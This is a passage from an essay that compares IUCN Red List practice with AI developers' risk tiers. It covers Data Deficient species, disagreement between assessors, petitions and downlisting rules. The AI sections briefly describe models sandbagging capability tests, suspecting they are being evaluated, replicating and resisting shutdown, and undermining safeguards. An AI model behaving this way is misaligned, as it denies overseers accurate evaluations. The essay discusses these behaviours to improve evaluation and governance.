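A more relevant check came from an update of the Red List after the team had trained the model. Assessors moved 123 species out of Data Deficient, and the model had classed 94 of them (76 per cent) correctly. It had predicted 63 threatened species and the assessors found 62, because its 15 false alarms and 14 misses nearly cancelled out. So the model may be quite good at estimating a total even though it gets one species in four wrong. Half of the 123 turned out to be threatened, which is also direct evidence that Data Deficient species are worse off than average. But the 123 were not a random sample,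 because assessors can reassign a species only once somebody has learned more about it, and people may look harder for species they are worried about.

The finding that Data Deficient species are threatened more often than species with known tiers is more certain than the headline figure of 56 per cent. That figure counts every species that the model placed on the threatened side of a cut-off. The model also gave each species a probability of being threatened, and the average for the Data Deficient species was 43 per cent. If the probabilities are accurate, this average is a better estimate of the share of the group that is threatened. Among species with known tiers, the average was 26 per cent, close to the true share of 28 per cent. A reasonable estimate is that 40 to 60 per cent of the Data Deficient species with maps are threatened.

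The model could also be classifying some species as threatened because they are poorly surveyed. A species that few people have looked for will have few records and probably a small mapped range, which makes it look threatened. The team also did not separate species by the reason for their listing, and left out birds, few of which are Data Deficient.

Other models, using different methods and sets of species, give similar results for mammals and very different ones for reptiles:

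| Data Deficient group | Share threatened, Borgelt and colleagues | Share threatened, other models |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 61% | 64% (land mammals only) |
| Amphibians | 85% | 63% |
| Reptiles | 59% | 19% and 29% |

The reptile figure of 29 per cent comes from *Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated*, which puts the share for reptiles with known tiers at 21 per cent. The 19 per cent figure covers only 292 land species, whereas Borgelt's team included over a thousand reptiles, some of them marine. Even so, the estimates differ threefold, so nobody should use such a model to assign a tier to a single reptile species. In *Inferring the extinction risk of marine fish to inform global conservation priorities*, researchers who build such models accept that the models will never replace direct evaluation based on good data.

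### Neglect of Data Deficient species

Critics of the Data Deficient category worry that donors and lawmakers overlook the species in it. A law that protects the three threatened tiers automatically leaves these species out, as does a fund that works down the list by tier. Borgelt and colleagues point out that some users treat these species as not threatened, and that most studies of biodiversity loss ignore them. Without data, managers also can't tell whether a species needs help or what kind.

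IUCN responds that nobody should treat a Data Deficient species as safe, and that the listing is a request for more information. If IUCN moved all these species into the threatened tiers, it would probably be wrong about half of them, and surveys would look less urgent because the species would already have a threat category. But an instruction not to assume safety doesn't specify what a government should do instead, so in practice the species may get no help.

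A more useful response is to find the species that assessors could now move out of the Data Deficient category. *Prioritizing the reassessment of data deficient species on the IUCN Red List* (Cazalis, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do this. According to NatureServe, which took part, the method considers how likely a species is to get a new tier, what has changed since its last assessment, and whether it might be losing habitat. Prediction is better used to choose which species to reassess first than to assign tiers, because a wrong prediction then only sends an assessor to the wrong species first.

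### Three ways to report a share

Data Deficient species also make it hard to say what share of a group is threatened. Conservationists use three formulas. In all of them, *T* is the number of threatened species, *D* the number of Data Deficient ones, and *N* the number of assessed species that are not extinct. (Since 2022, according to IUCN's *What's New*, *T* has also included species that are Extinct in the Wild.)

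The same formulas work for AI models. Suppose developers have released 20 models, of which 4 exceed a capability threshold and 6 have had no adequate test. The Red List column uses the totals for December 2026 and assumes that 14 per cent of species are still Data Deficient.

| Formula | Assumption about the unknown cases | Red List | 20 AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* / *N* | None is over the threshold | 28% | 4/20 = 20% |
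| *T* / (*N* − *D*) | They are like the known cases | 33% | 4/14 = 29% |
| (*T* + *D*) / *N* | All are over the threshold | 42% | 10/20 = 50% |

The top and bottom rows are limits that hold whatever the unknown cases turn out to be. The middle row is an estimate that leaves out the unknown cases, so it is accurate only if they resemble the known ones. For the Red List, they probably don't. If the 6 untested AI models were over the threshold twice as often as the tested ones, the ratio Borgelt's team found for species, about 3.4 of them would be over it and the true share would be 37 per cent.

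Nobody knows whether the middle estimate is too high or too low for AI. The 29 per cent is too high if developers skip tests on weak models because the answer seems obvious, and too low if they lack adequate tests for their strongest models because the existing ones are too easy. Anyone who reports such a share should therefore give all three numbers. A developer that reported only the 20 per cent would be counting its untested models as safe.

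### How AI schemes treat missing evidence

OpenAI's Research Categories look at first like a Data Deficient tier. OpenAI tracks a danger fully only if it meets five conditions. There has to be a plausible route to harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, severe harm at the end of the route, something that people couldn't already do with older tools, and damage that is immediate or that nobody could repair. Dangers that fail a condition but still worry the company can become Research Categories. The 2025 framework has five:

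- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, spreading and resisting shutdown
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI promises to study how harm could happen in these areas, develop better tests and share summaries where feasible. It also lists possible responses, such as requiring a report on safeguards against the model itself causing harm, which it may do if a model is rated High or Critical in a tracked area. For nuclear weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is classified, it would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

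Research Categories only partly resemble Data Deficient, because a Research Category covers a kind of danger, whereas Data Deficient applies to one species. The IUCN equivalent would be a statement in its guidelines that it had no workable criterion for disease, which would tell readers about the criteria but not about any particular species. Some areas are also Research Categories for reasons other than poor measurement. For example, OpenAI includes abilities that do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards it relies on elsewhere.

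Because a danger must be measurable to get a High or Critical threshold, a danger that nobody can build a good test for gets neither, and no model can trigger the safeguards that go with them. OpenAI can reasonably say that a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But a developer that has put less work into testing will then have fewer obligations, when it should have more.

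Persuasion is closer to Not Evaluated. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it from the framework, and the company deals with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

For a single model, the closest equivalent to a Data Deficient finding is a decision by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to ask for more research before it rules on a threshold. This step is internal, so outsiders may never hear of it. When a developer releases a model without publishing any test results, outsiders can't tell whether the developer ran no tests, ran tests that settled nothing, or found that the model was well below every threshold. On the Red List, these three cases would be Not Evaluated, Data Deficient and Least Concern, respectively.

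Sometimes a developer has a good reason not to test a model. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no further safety measures for a model derived from one rated below High, unless it sees signs of a significant jump in ability. This resembles a Red List assessor's use of indirect evidence. It seems sensible as long as the developer publishes the inference and names the parent model.

### Test results that leave the tier open

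A developer can also have plenty of results and still not know the model's tier. This can happen when the test is too easy, or when the model deliberately underperforms or suspects it is being tested.

A saturated test, on which models get nearly everything right, can still rule out the lower tiers if it directly measures the ability in the criterion, such as writing working exploits. Under IUCN's rule, the model would then not qualify as Data Deficient, and the developer would have to choose among the higher tiers. If a saturated test measures something less closely tied to the criterion, as Anthropic's quick biology tests do, nearly every tier remains possible.

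A low score can understate what a model is able to do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. The bound is even less informative if the model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's remedy is to set a cautious upper bound, but how much this can help depends on what the developer knows about the model's ability to hide its skills.

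Suppose a model writes working exploits for 30 per cent of recent software flaws. The developer then instructs copies of the model to do badly, and finds that they can hide up to 35 percentage points of ability without being caught, so the upper bound on the model's true success rate is 65 per cent. If the lower tier starts at 20 per cent and the upper tier at 60 (both placeholder figures), the model could be in either, and the developer can choose between them using a stated risk tolerance. If the developer does not know how much the model could hide, the true rate might be anything from 30 to 100 per cent. The evidence is then insufficient, because an upper bound of 100 per cent gives no information.

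A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects evidence about its behaviour more than evidence about its skills. For example, a developer might test whether a model does what the developer intends when it could do otherwise, and find that in 96 per cent of cases the model considers that it might be in a test.

That wouldn't prove the results wrong, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anyway. A developer could check by comparing the cases where the model raised the possibility of a test with those where it didn't. But at 96 per cent, it would not have raised the possibility in only 20 of 500 cases, and those might be unusual in other ways. The model might also have had suspicions that it didn't write down. So a developer could run thousands of these tests and still know little about how the model acts in ordinary use, much as the chemists can study the frog's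 poison in detail without learning how many frogs there are.

### An "insufficient evidence" tier

AI developers already treat some models as over a threshold because they can't rule out that the models have crossed it. A separate tier would add a public record of how often they do this without any usable evidence, and why.

The Red List's experience suggests keeping such a tier narrow. OpenAI's position on Astra in early August 2026 would not have qualified, because the only doubt was whether the model was High or Critical. A developer should use the tier only if it has tried every indicator for that danger and can exclude neither the bottom tier nor the top one. It should also publish the reason, as IUCN's assessors do with their flags:

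| Situation | Label | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran no test | Not evaluated | Any valid test |
| A direct test is saturated | The highest tier still plausible | A harder test |
| The only tests are loose substitutes | Insufficient evidence | A trial closer to the real task |
| The model may have held back by an unknown amount | Insufficient evidence | A measured limit on how much it can hide |
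| The model suspected nearly every behaviour test | Insufficient evidence on behaviour | Monitoring of real use, or tests it can't tell from real use |

The simplest rule for default safeguards is to apply those of the highest tier the developer has not ruled out. This could be a large burden. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, and under the 2025 framework a model at Critical could have halted development. A developer should therefore be able to use indirect evidence, as Red List assessors do. If good tests have placed a clearly more capable model below Critical, its weaker relative can have the lower tier's safeguards too.

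Some protections should apply whatever the tier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes containing models in closed environments during research and monitoring them closely once staff start using them. Such measures suit a model with unknown abilities because the developer can apply them without assigning a tier.

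The default also affects whether developers want to test their models. Suppose a company privately thinks a good test has a 40 per cent chance of putting its model over a threshold. If untested models count as below the threshold, the test can only add safeguards, so the company has a reason not to run it. If untested models count as above the threshold, the test has a 60 per cent chance of removing safeguards the company would otherwise have to keep. A Red List assessor who chooses Data Deficient gains little beyond avoiding an argument, but an AI company could gain months of sales by leaving a model untested. AI risk tiers therefore need the stricter default more than the Red List does.

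However, the stricter default also tempts companies to escape the safeguards by choosing tests that their models are likely to fail. The lack of lorikeet sightings counted as evidence only because birdwatchers would probably have noticed the bird. Similarly, a low score should move a model out of "insufficient evidence" only if the developer has shown that the same test identifies a model known to be over the threshold, even when that model is trying to hide its ability. If no such model exists yet, the developer should have to validate the test another way, such as by showing that human experts can pass it, and outside testers should judge whether that is enough.

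"Not evaluated" should carry the strictest consequences of any label, or companies will leave their models unevaluated. Frontier models with that label should not be released. Applying the same rule to the many small models that hobbyists and universities publish would be unreasonable, so a scheme needs a simple first filter, such as a threshold for the amount of computing used in training or for the score on a general test. The filter will miss some small models with dangerous specialist skills. Regulators could reduce that risk by testing a random sample of the models below the threshold each year, which would also show whether the threshold is set correctly.

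## Getting different assessors to reach the same tier

Published criteria and a stated risk tolerance are of limited use if a species' tier still depends on who assesses it. If a donor compared an Endangered frog with a Vulnerable one, the difference in tier would reflect the assessors as much as the frogs' risk of extinction. About twenty years ago, researchers gave several people the same species to assess, and their assessments agreed less than most users of the Red List would probably expect.

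### Two tests with several assessors

Keith, McCarthy and colleagues (2004), in *Protocol for listing threatened species can forecast extinction*, had eight assessors apply classification protocols to 18 pairs of related birds or mammals, with one extinct and one surviving species in each pair. The data came from before the extinctions, so a good protocol should have ranked the extinct species as more at risk than its surviving relative.

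The protocols did best when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the estimates and combined the assessors' views. The ranks then matched the outcome in 70 to 80 per cent of pairs and contradicted it in 10 to 20 per cent, and the rest were presumably ties. That is roughly 13 pairs right, 3 wrong and 2 tied. Coin tosses would get at least 13 of the 16 untied pairs right only about once in a hundred attempts, so the protocols do contain information about extinction.

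Those figures are for a group, however. Individual assessors' performance varied substantially, which Akçakaya and colleagues attribute to assessors interpreting the same evidence differently. Their summary of the test, that assessors put the extinct species in high tiers and the surviving species in low ones, is more favorable than the original figures. IUCN lets one person assess a species alone and one other person review the result, so a Red List entry may not have the benefit of a group.

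In *The Consistency of Extinction Risk Classification Protocols* (2005), Regan, Burgman and colleagues gave 18 assessors identical information about 13 species. The assessors used it to estimate the inputs for three protocols, one each from the IUCN, NatureServe and the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission. Under each protocol, several species came out anywhere from low to high risk depending on the assessor. Agreement was 50 to 70 per cent for the highest-risk category, 20 to 40 per cent for the lowest, and poor for those in between. The protocols also corresponded unpredictably with one another.

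Disagreement in the middle is a problem because the line between threatened and non-threatened species falls there. Thirteen species is a small sample, though, and IUCN has revised its guidelines many times since. Nobody seems to have repeated either test with the current version. More recently, Cazalis, Di Marco and colleagues concluded in *Bridging the research-implementation gap in IUCN Red List assessments* that the guidelines had improved but that substantial discrepancies remained between groups of species and between regions.

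### Agreement beyond chance

A percentage of agreement can make assessors look more consistent than they are, especially when most cases belong in one tier. Suppose two assessors rate the same 20 AI models as high or low:

| | Second assessor: low | Second assessor: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: low | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| First assessor: high | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 20 |

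The two assessors agree on 15 of the 20 models, or 75 per cent. But both rate most models low, so they would often agree even if each assigned the same number of low and high ratings at random. The chance that both would rate a given model low is 13/20 × 16/20, or 0.52, and the chance that both would rate it high is 7/20 × 4/20, or 0.07. They would therefore agree on about 59 per cent of models by chance.

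Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement the assessors achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (0.75 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.16 / 0.41 ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The low value makes sense if we ignore the easy cases. Of the 8 models that at least one assessor rated high, the assessors agreed on only 3.

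Some of the disagreement arises because the first assessor is stricter. The first rated seven models high and the second only four, so they would have disagreed on at least three even if they had ranked all 20 in the same order. With those totals, kappa cannot exceed about 0.63. Agreeing on a risk tolerance might help assessors like these more than further training in how to read test results.

Kappa also has problems. It depends on how common each tier is, so the same 75 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.50 if half the models were rated high. If both assessors rated every model low, they would agree completely, but kappa would be undefined because it would be zero divided by zero. Twenty models are also far too few for a precise estimate. The margin of error around 0.39 is roughly 0.46 either way, and reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 400 models. IUCN could easily find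 400 species for such a test, but AI companies have far fewer frontier models, so they would learn more by having many people rate each one, as Regan's team did with species.

### Where the differences come from

Assessors can reach different tiers because they have different data, read the same data differently, have different risk tolerances or misapply the criteria. Regan's team gave every assessor the same information, so differences in data can't explain the team's results.

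All four causes appeared in a dispute over the long-tailed macaque, a monkey that laboratories use to test drugs and vaccines. IUCN moved the species from Vulnerable to Endangered in 2022. The National Association for Biomedical Research (NABR), a US lobby group that represents companies in the macaque trade, petitioned against the listing in September 2023, and NABR (2024) announced an expanded petition the following February. IUCN's Standards and Petitions Committee ruled in June 2024. Much of the argument concerned one protected area in Cambodia, where researchers had counted macaques from 2010 to 2020. IUCN (2024) sets out the positions as follows:

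| Question | Assessors in 2022 | Petitioners | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation length | 13.9 years | 9 years | About 10 years |
| Trend at the Cambodian site over ten years | A 50% decline | Stable | A decline of just under 30% |
| Macaques often live near people | This adds to the risk | The species can't be at risk of extinction | It shows flexibility but probably adds to the risk |

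The two sides relied partly on different data. The assessors had left out a study of a site where people feed the monkeys and give them medical care. The committee considered the study relevant but unrepresentative. The assessors also cited recent evidence that was partly unpublished. One report that the committee could check added a 2022 count of 1,344 macaques to the Cambodian series, which raised the estimated decline to more than 4 per cent a year.

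Generation length was open to interpretation. The assessors based their figure partly on records of captive animals, which may live longer than wild ones. The committee used a field study in which the oldest breeding macaques were 24. However, this correction would not have changed the tier. A population that loses 30 per cent every ten years loses about 62 per cent over three generations of 9 years, 66 per cent over three of 10 years and 77 per cent over three of 13.9 years. All of these losses fall between the thresholds for Endangered (50 per cent) and Critically Endangered (80 per cent).

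Risk tolerance made much more difference. The Cambodian researchers had called the population at this site stable because only 71 per cent of their repeated calculations showed a decline, short of the 95 per cent they required. The committee replied that such a strict standard mainly guards against reporting a false decline, and makes it easier to miss a real one. It considered 71 per cent enough, in a precautionary but realistic assessment, to suspect a reduction of more than 60 per cent over three generations.

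The assessors also made a plain mistake. They apparently got their figure of 50 per cent by comparing the first and last counts in a series that fluctuated a lot, whereas the committee fitted a curve to all the counts. A population that halved every ten years would lose about 95 per cent in three of the assessors' generations, enough for Critically Endangered. The assessors didn't take the calculation that far, but this mistake could have changed the tier, unlike the one about generation length.

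### How IUCN tries to reduce them

**Guidelines** address differences in interpretation by specifying how to measure each quantity. They are probably necessary, but they only help if assessors follow them. Since 2011 they have included an instruction to fit statistical models when calculating past reductions in highly variable populations. Eleven years later, the macaque assessors still compared two endpoints, and the result went through review and was published.

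*IUCN Red List Assessor Training* is a free, self-paced online course. Regan and colleagues recommended training manuals, and Akçakaya and colleagues draw the same lesson from the 2004 test. It is reasonable to infer that training helps assessors agree, but no experiment seems to have compared trained with untrained assessors.

IUCN (2013) published documentation standards together with a set of consistency checks. Documentation lets others find out why assessors disagree, even if it doesn't make them agree. In the macaque assessment, the committee thought the evidence supported Endangered but found it poorly organised, and told the assessors to replace words such as "insidious" with objective language. It also required a table of threats and population trends for each region, an account of how they had consulted experts, and the range of plausible tiers.

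Red List reviewers must not have taken part in the assessment or contributed data to it, and each must sign a conflict-of-interest declaration (IUCN, 2022). They can still be close colleagues of the assessors, because IUCN's approved procedure lets them belong to the same specialist group and even review an assessment at the workshop where others are writing it (IUCN, 2016).

The 2004 test is some evidence that review helps, since combining assessors' views improved the results. But having eight people rate a species separately is a stronger check than having one person read another's finished argument. A reviewer who sees the proposed tier first will probably look for reasons to accept it. In the macaque ruling, the committee suggested Delphi methods, in which experts typically give estimates separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. These methods preserve some independence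 while letting people correct each other.

BirdLife goes further than IUCN requires by discussing proposed changes to birds' tiers on a public forum. In 2026 it took comments from 1 to 17 May, posted preliminary decisions on 22 May and allowed further comments until the end of the month. Final decisions followed on 8 June, before BirdLife sent the assessments to IUCN. Anyone with a better map or a survey the assessors had missed could therefore submit it before publication.

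IUCN's Red List Unit checks a random sample of the specialist groups' assessments and looks for inconsistencies between large assessment projects. It is the only body in the process that routinely sees how frog and palm specialists apply the same rule. Akçakaya and colleagues describe the unit as small and overstretched, so it can't recheck everything. There is no published measure of how many errors it catches.

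**Petitions.** Anyone can challenge a current listing. According to IUCN's *Assessment Petitions*, the arguments must concern the criteria and the supporting documents, and political, emotional or economic reasons don't count. A lobby group can therefore petition because a listing costs its members money, as long as it doesn't use that as an argument. The committee makes a binding ruling. Formal challenges are rare, but a few are well known, such as the dispute over the hawksbill turtle. IUCN (2024) reports that the committee ruled on one petition in 2023.

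In the macaque case, the petition improved the assessment without changing the tier. The committee gave the assessors eight months to submit a new assessment. If they had failed, IUCN would have withdrawn the 2022 assessment and restored the species' previous tier. In the meantime, the macaque stayed Endangered, with a public label showing that the listing was under petition. The new assessment, published on 10 October 2025, found a decline of 50 to 70 per cent over three decades, according to Mongabay's *IUCN upholds long-tailed macaques endangered status after complaint* (2025).

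The process took 25 months and did not satisfy the petitioners. NABR again alleged a possible conflict of interest, without giving details in its press release. An internal IUCN investigation had found no breach of the conflict-of-interest policy in the original assessment. That finding may well be right, but IUCN was investigating its own process, and the lead author of the 2022 assessment was also a co-author of the new one. New assessors would have made the result more convincing.

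**Software.** IUCN's database has a calculator that works out the tier from an assessor's estimates. This can prevent arithmetic mistakes, but Regan's assessors differed in the estimates themselves, which the calculator doesn't check. At an earlier stage, the web platform sRedList helps assessors prepare data and automates parts of the analysis, particularly the mapping, so two people who start from the same data and settings should get the same result.

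Shared software should reduce disagreement, but it can also spread mistakes. If a habitat map wrongly shows plantations as forest, every assessor who uses it will make the same error, and their agreement will look reassuring. Getting assessors to use software has also been a problem. Cazalis and colleagues reviewed 98 studies from 2001 to mid-2021 that predicted Red List tiers or looked for traits and pressures linked to extinction risk, and found that assessors had adopted very few of the methods. They recommend working more closely with assessors and making platforms easier to use, which sRedList attempts to do.

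Combining several assessors' views and carrying uncertainty through the calculation have the best evidence of these remedies, because the 2004 test measured an improvement. The case for the others rests mostly on common sense and individual examples. They are still worth keeping, since a documentation standard takes little work and an error in a published tier can last for years. But a designer of an AI scheme who could adopt only one remedy should probably add assessors before writing a longer manual.

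### How AI developers rated similar models

AI ratings can also differ because each developer writes its own criteria. Regan's team faced a similar situation when they compared IUCN's protocol with the other two and found that the results did not correspond predictably.

Cybersecurity ratings from February 2026 show the problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a leading model within the same two weeks that month. Nobody has shown that the three were equally good at hacking, but they were close competitors in programming, a related skill.

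| Model | Developer's rating in cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution and without definitive evidence |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Past the alert threshold but below the critical level |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | No tier, because Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity |

A government official could not safely conclude from these labels alone that OpenAI's model was the most dangerous or Anthropic's the least. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had outgrown the company's existing cybersecurity tests, so the lack of a tier was not evidence that its skills were weak. OpenAI and Google might have had similar evidence and described it differently, since OpenAI assigned High because it could not rule that level out, while Google has a separate alert for models that may be getting close to a threshold. Or the models might have differed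 in capability. Each model was rated only once, by a different company under different rules, so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

An experiment like Regan's could show whether assessors reach different tiers because companies' criteria differ or because assessors apply the same criteria differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each contribute test results for a few older models, ten in all, and a team from each company could rate every model under all three companies' cybersecurity thresholds, producing 90 ratings. Anthropic would have to draft a threshold first. If the teams mostly agreed when they applied OpenAI's definition of High, but the three companies' definitions gave different results, the cause would be the criteria. If the teams disagreed under a single definition, the cause would be its wording or the teams' risk tolerances. Staff would probably recognise their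 own company's models even without the names, so the organisers should check whether each team rated those more leniently.

The exercise would need no new models and little computing, and older models are less commercially sensitive. In a partial precedent, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for signs of misaligned behaviour in 2025, but did not assign tiers under each other's policies.

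### Outside review of AI ratings

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026 calls for outside review of the company's Risk Reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment of the company's reasoning. This is in some ways more demanding than a Red List review, because outsiders can read the reviewers' criticisms and not just the final result.

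When Anthropic introduced the policy, however, it said that its models did not yet require such a review, though it was already testing the process. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review and approve the reviewers, which helps fill that gap and reduces the company's control. But reviewers who work from the company's report may not discover that a test was badly run, and Anthropic does not appear to be bound by their verdict. They would also be judging whether Anthropic had applied its own thresholds sensibly, which would not make its ratings comparable with Google's.

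A company that signs the EU Code of Practice agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. It can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The search must include a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

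The exemption for similar models is reasonable in principle, but the company makes the initial judgement that two models are similar, and Regan's assessors differed on judgements of that kind. A shortage of evaluators is also plausible, because few organisations can test for dangerous biology, and many of those want to keep working with the companies. Meta declined to sign the code. The most serious limit on consistency is that each company defines its own risk tiers. Two excellent evaluators could test equally capable models and place them in different tiers because the companies had set different thresholds.

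A better arrangement would keep the outside testers and give them common thresholds. At least two teams should rate each model before seeing the developer's rating or each other's. If their ratings differ, they should publish all of them and explain why. A second team would add to the cost, but by far less than a developer spends on training a frontier model, and the 2004 test suggests that the extra opinions are worth having.

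### Who could hear a petition

Nobody outside the companies can make a binding ruling that a model belongs in OpenAI's High tier or has reached one of Google's critical levels. Critics can publish an objection and hope the company responds. A petition system would need a body with access to the evidence, expertise in testing and the authority to change a model's tier.

| Possible body | In its favour | Against it |
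|---|---|---|
| The developer's own board or trust | Access to confidential results | Tied to one company, so it can't make ratings consistent between companies |
| An industry association | Knowledge of several companies' methods | Its members pay for it and compete with one another |
| A government testing institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Strong technical staff, experience with unreleased models | Usually no power to overrule a company |
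| The European Commission's AI Office | Legal powers, including access to models | Covers only the EU market and enforces the law, not companies' private tiers |

The AI Office comes closest to a workable choice. Under the AI Act, businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain that its provider has broken the rules, and an independent scientific panel can formally alert the office to a risk. The Commission can then evaluate the model, with outside experts if necessary, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers. These procedures were not designed for appeals against a tier, but companies that sign the code promise to define tiers and use them, so the office could at least receive a complaint that a company had misapplied its own definition.

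IUCN's rule about admissible arguments would carry over well. A petitioner should have to identify the threshold and the evidence, and a general objection to the company or to AI would not be enough. The petitioners in the macaque case could read the assessment and most of the studies behind it, but much of the evidence for an AI rating is confidential, sometimes for good reason. Published instructions for finding browser flaws, for example, would help attackers. The body hearing the petition should therefore be able to demand the full results even if the petitioner never sees them.

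The process would have to be much faster for AI. Taking 25 months is acceptable when assessing a monkey with a ten-year generation length, but OpenAI took less than a month to go from being unable to rule out Critical for Astra to confirming it. A ruling within 30 days might be feasible if the developer had already documented its reasoning.

The harder choice is which tier should apply while the petition is pending. IUCN leaves the existing tier in place, which does little harm because no action follows from it automatically. For AI, the same rule would let a company keep selling a model that it had rated too low. But if every petition raised the tier immediately, a company could delay a rival's product by filing one. NABR's members had a financial interest in a lower tier for the macaque, and AI companies would have just as strong an interest in higher tiers for one another's models. The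 panel could spend perhaps three days screening each petition, reject weak ones, and temporarily impose the higher tier's safeguards only if the petitioner had produced specific evidence, such as a working attack that the developer's tests had missed.

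## Moving a case to a higher or lower tier

A petition can change a species' tier, but most changes come from ordinary reassessments. When reassessing a species under the *Red List Guidelines*, assessors should move it to a higher-risk tier without delay, but may move it to a lower-risk tier only when it has met none of the higher tier's criteria for at least five years. If the original listing was a mistake, they can correct it without the five-year wait once they have checked the species against all the criteria again.

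The five years run from the date when the data show that the species stopped qualifying for its current tier. If a fern stopped qualifying in 2019 but isn't reassessed until 2026, assessors can move it immediately. If nobody can identify the year, the wait starts with the current assessment, so poor monitoring can keep a recovering species in its old tier for another five years. A species leaving Extinct in the Wild must wait five years or until its reintroduced population produces viable offspring, whichever takes longer.

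### Reasons for the asymmetry

A waiting period stops a species near a threshold from switching back and forth between categories. Suppose yearly counts of an island parrot are 240, 260, 245, 262, 270, 258, 275, 281 and 290 mature individuals. The limit for Endangered under criterion D is 250, so without a wait the parrot would go from Endangered to Vulnerable, back to Endangered, and back to Vulnerable within four years. With the wait, it stays Endangered until the ninth count, five years after it last rose above the limit. Small changes in a count are often counting error, and donors and governments can't plan around a tier that changes every year.

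Lowering a species' tier too early can do more harm than raising it too early. People may stop the work that was keeping the species alive, whereas raising the tier too early may send some money to a species that didn't need it. Decline can also be much faster than recovery. The Montserrat oriole went from Near Threatened in 1994 to Critically Endangered in 2000, after volcanic eruptions destroyed two thirds of its remaining habitat. According to IUCN, the Rodrigues warbler took from 1996 to 2025 to move from Critically Endangered to Least Concern.

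*Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* lists the wait before a species can move to a lower tier among the reasons the Red List undercounts species that are improving. Another is the width of the tiers. A bird species that increased from 300 to 900 mature individuals would still be Vulnerable under criterion D, although its population had tripled.

### Telling genuine change from new knowledge

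A species can also change tier when its risk of extinction hasn't changed, so assessors must record a reason for every move. A change is genuine if the species' risk rose or fell, and non-genuine if it came from new information, revised criteria, a change in how biologists divide up species, wrong data, a misreading of the criteria or a change in the assessor's attitude to risk. For example, if a group of sharks moves to a higher tier because its assessors became more precautionary, the change is non-genuine.

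Often both kinds of change happen together. IUCN's test is whether the genuine part would have been enough by itself to cross the threshold. The guidelines give two imaginary species that both rise from an estimated 150 individuals to 400, and so from Endangered to Vulnerable:

| | First species | Second species |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate | 150 | 150 |
| Real growth in the known population | 200 | 50 |
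| Stable population that nobody had known about | 50 | 200 |
| Earlier estimate plus real growth | 350, above the limit of 250 | 200, below the limit |
| Reason recorded | Genuine change | New information |

Assessors also have to assign a genuine change to the right period. The Ethiopian bush-crow moved from Vulnerable to Endangered in 2005, but later analysis showed that its decline had probably passed the threshold between 1994 and 2000, so IUCN recorded the change in that period. Otherwise, a chart of bird extinction risk would show the deterioration several years late.

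### The Red List Index

The Red List Index uses these records to show in one number how the extinction risk of a group of species is changing. The current formula comes from *Improvements to the Red List Index*, which gives Least Concern a weight of 0, Near Threatened 1, Vulnerable 2, Endangered 3, Critically Endangered 4 and Extinct 5:

RLI = 1 − (sum of the species' weights) / (5 × *N*)

*N* is the number of assessed species, excluding those that are Data Deficient or were already Extinct at the first assessment. An index of 1 means every species is Least Concern, and 0 means every species is Extinct.

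Take a group of ten species:

| Tier | Number of species | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least Concern | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Vulnerable | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Endangered | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Critically Endangered | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | | 11 |

The index is 1 − 11/50, or 0.78. Suppose a later survey shows that one of the Vulnerable species, a beetle, has always been common. The beetle moves to Least Concern, the total falls to 9 and the index becomes 1 − 9/50, or 0.82. Analysts also correct the earlier value to 0.82, so that the change isn't mistaken for a conservation success. If the beetle had really recovered, the earlier value would stay at 0.78 and the index would rise by 0.04.

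This correction is called back-casting. As *Measuring trends in extinction risk* explains, analysts assume that a species' current tier has applied since its first assessment unless there is evidence of a genuine change. *Tracking the rising extinction risk of sharks and rays* applies the method to fish in the northeast Atlantic and the Mediterranean. If a species had moved out of Data Deficient by 2015, the researchers normally used its 2015 tier for the early 2000s too. They note that most changes of tier between IUCN assessments are non-genuine, so an index without back-casting would mainly track how much biologists had learned.

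Back-casting can hide real changes, though. If a snail declined between two assessments and nobody has evidence of when, it gets the later tier on both dates, so the index doesn't show the decline. The equal weights are also debatable, because a move from Critically Endangered to Extinct counts no more than one from Least Concern to Near Threatened, even though only the first is irreversible.

### Declaring a species extinct

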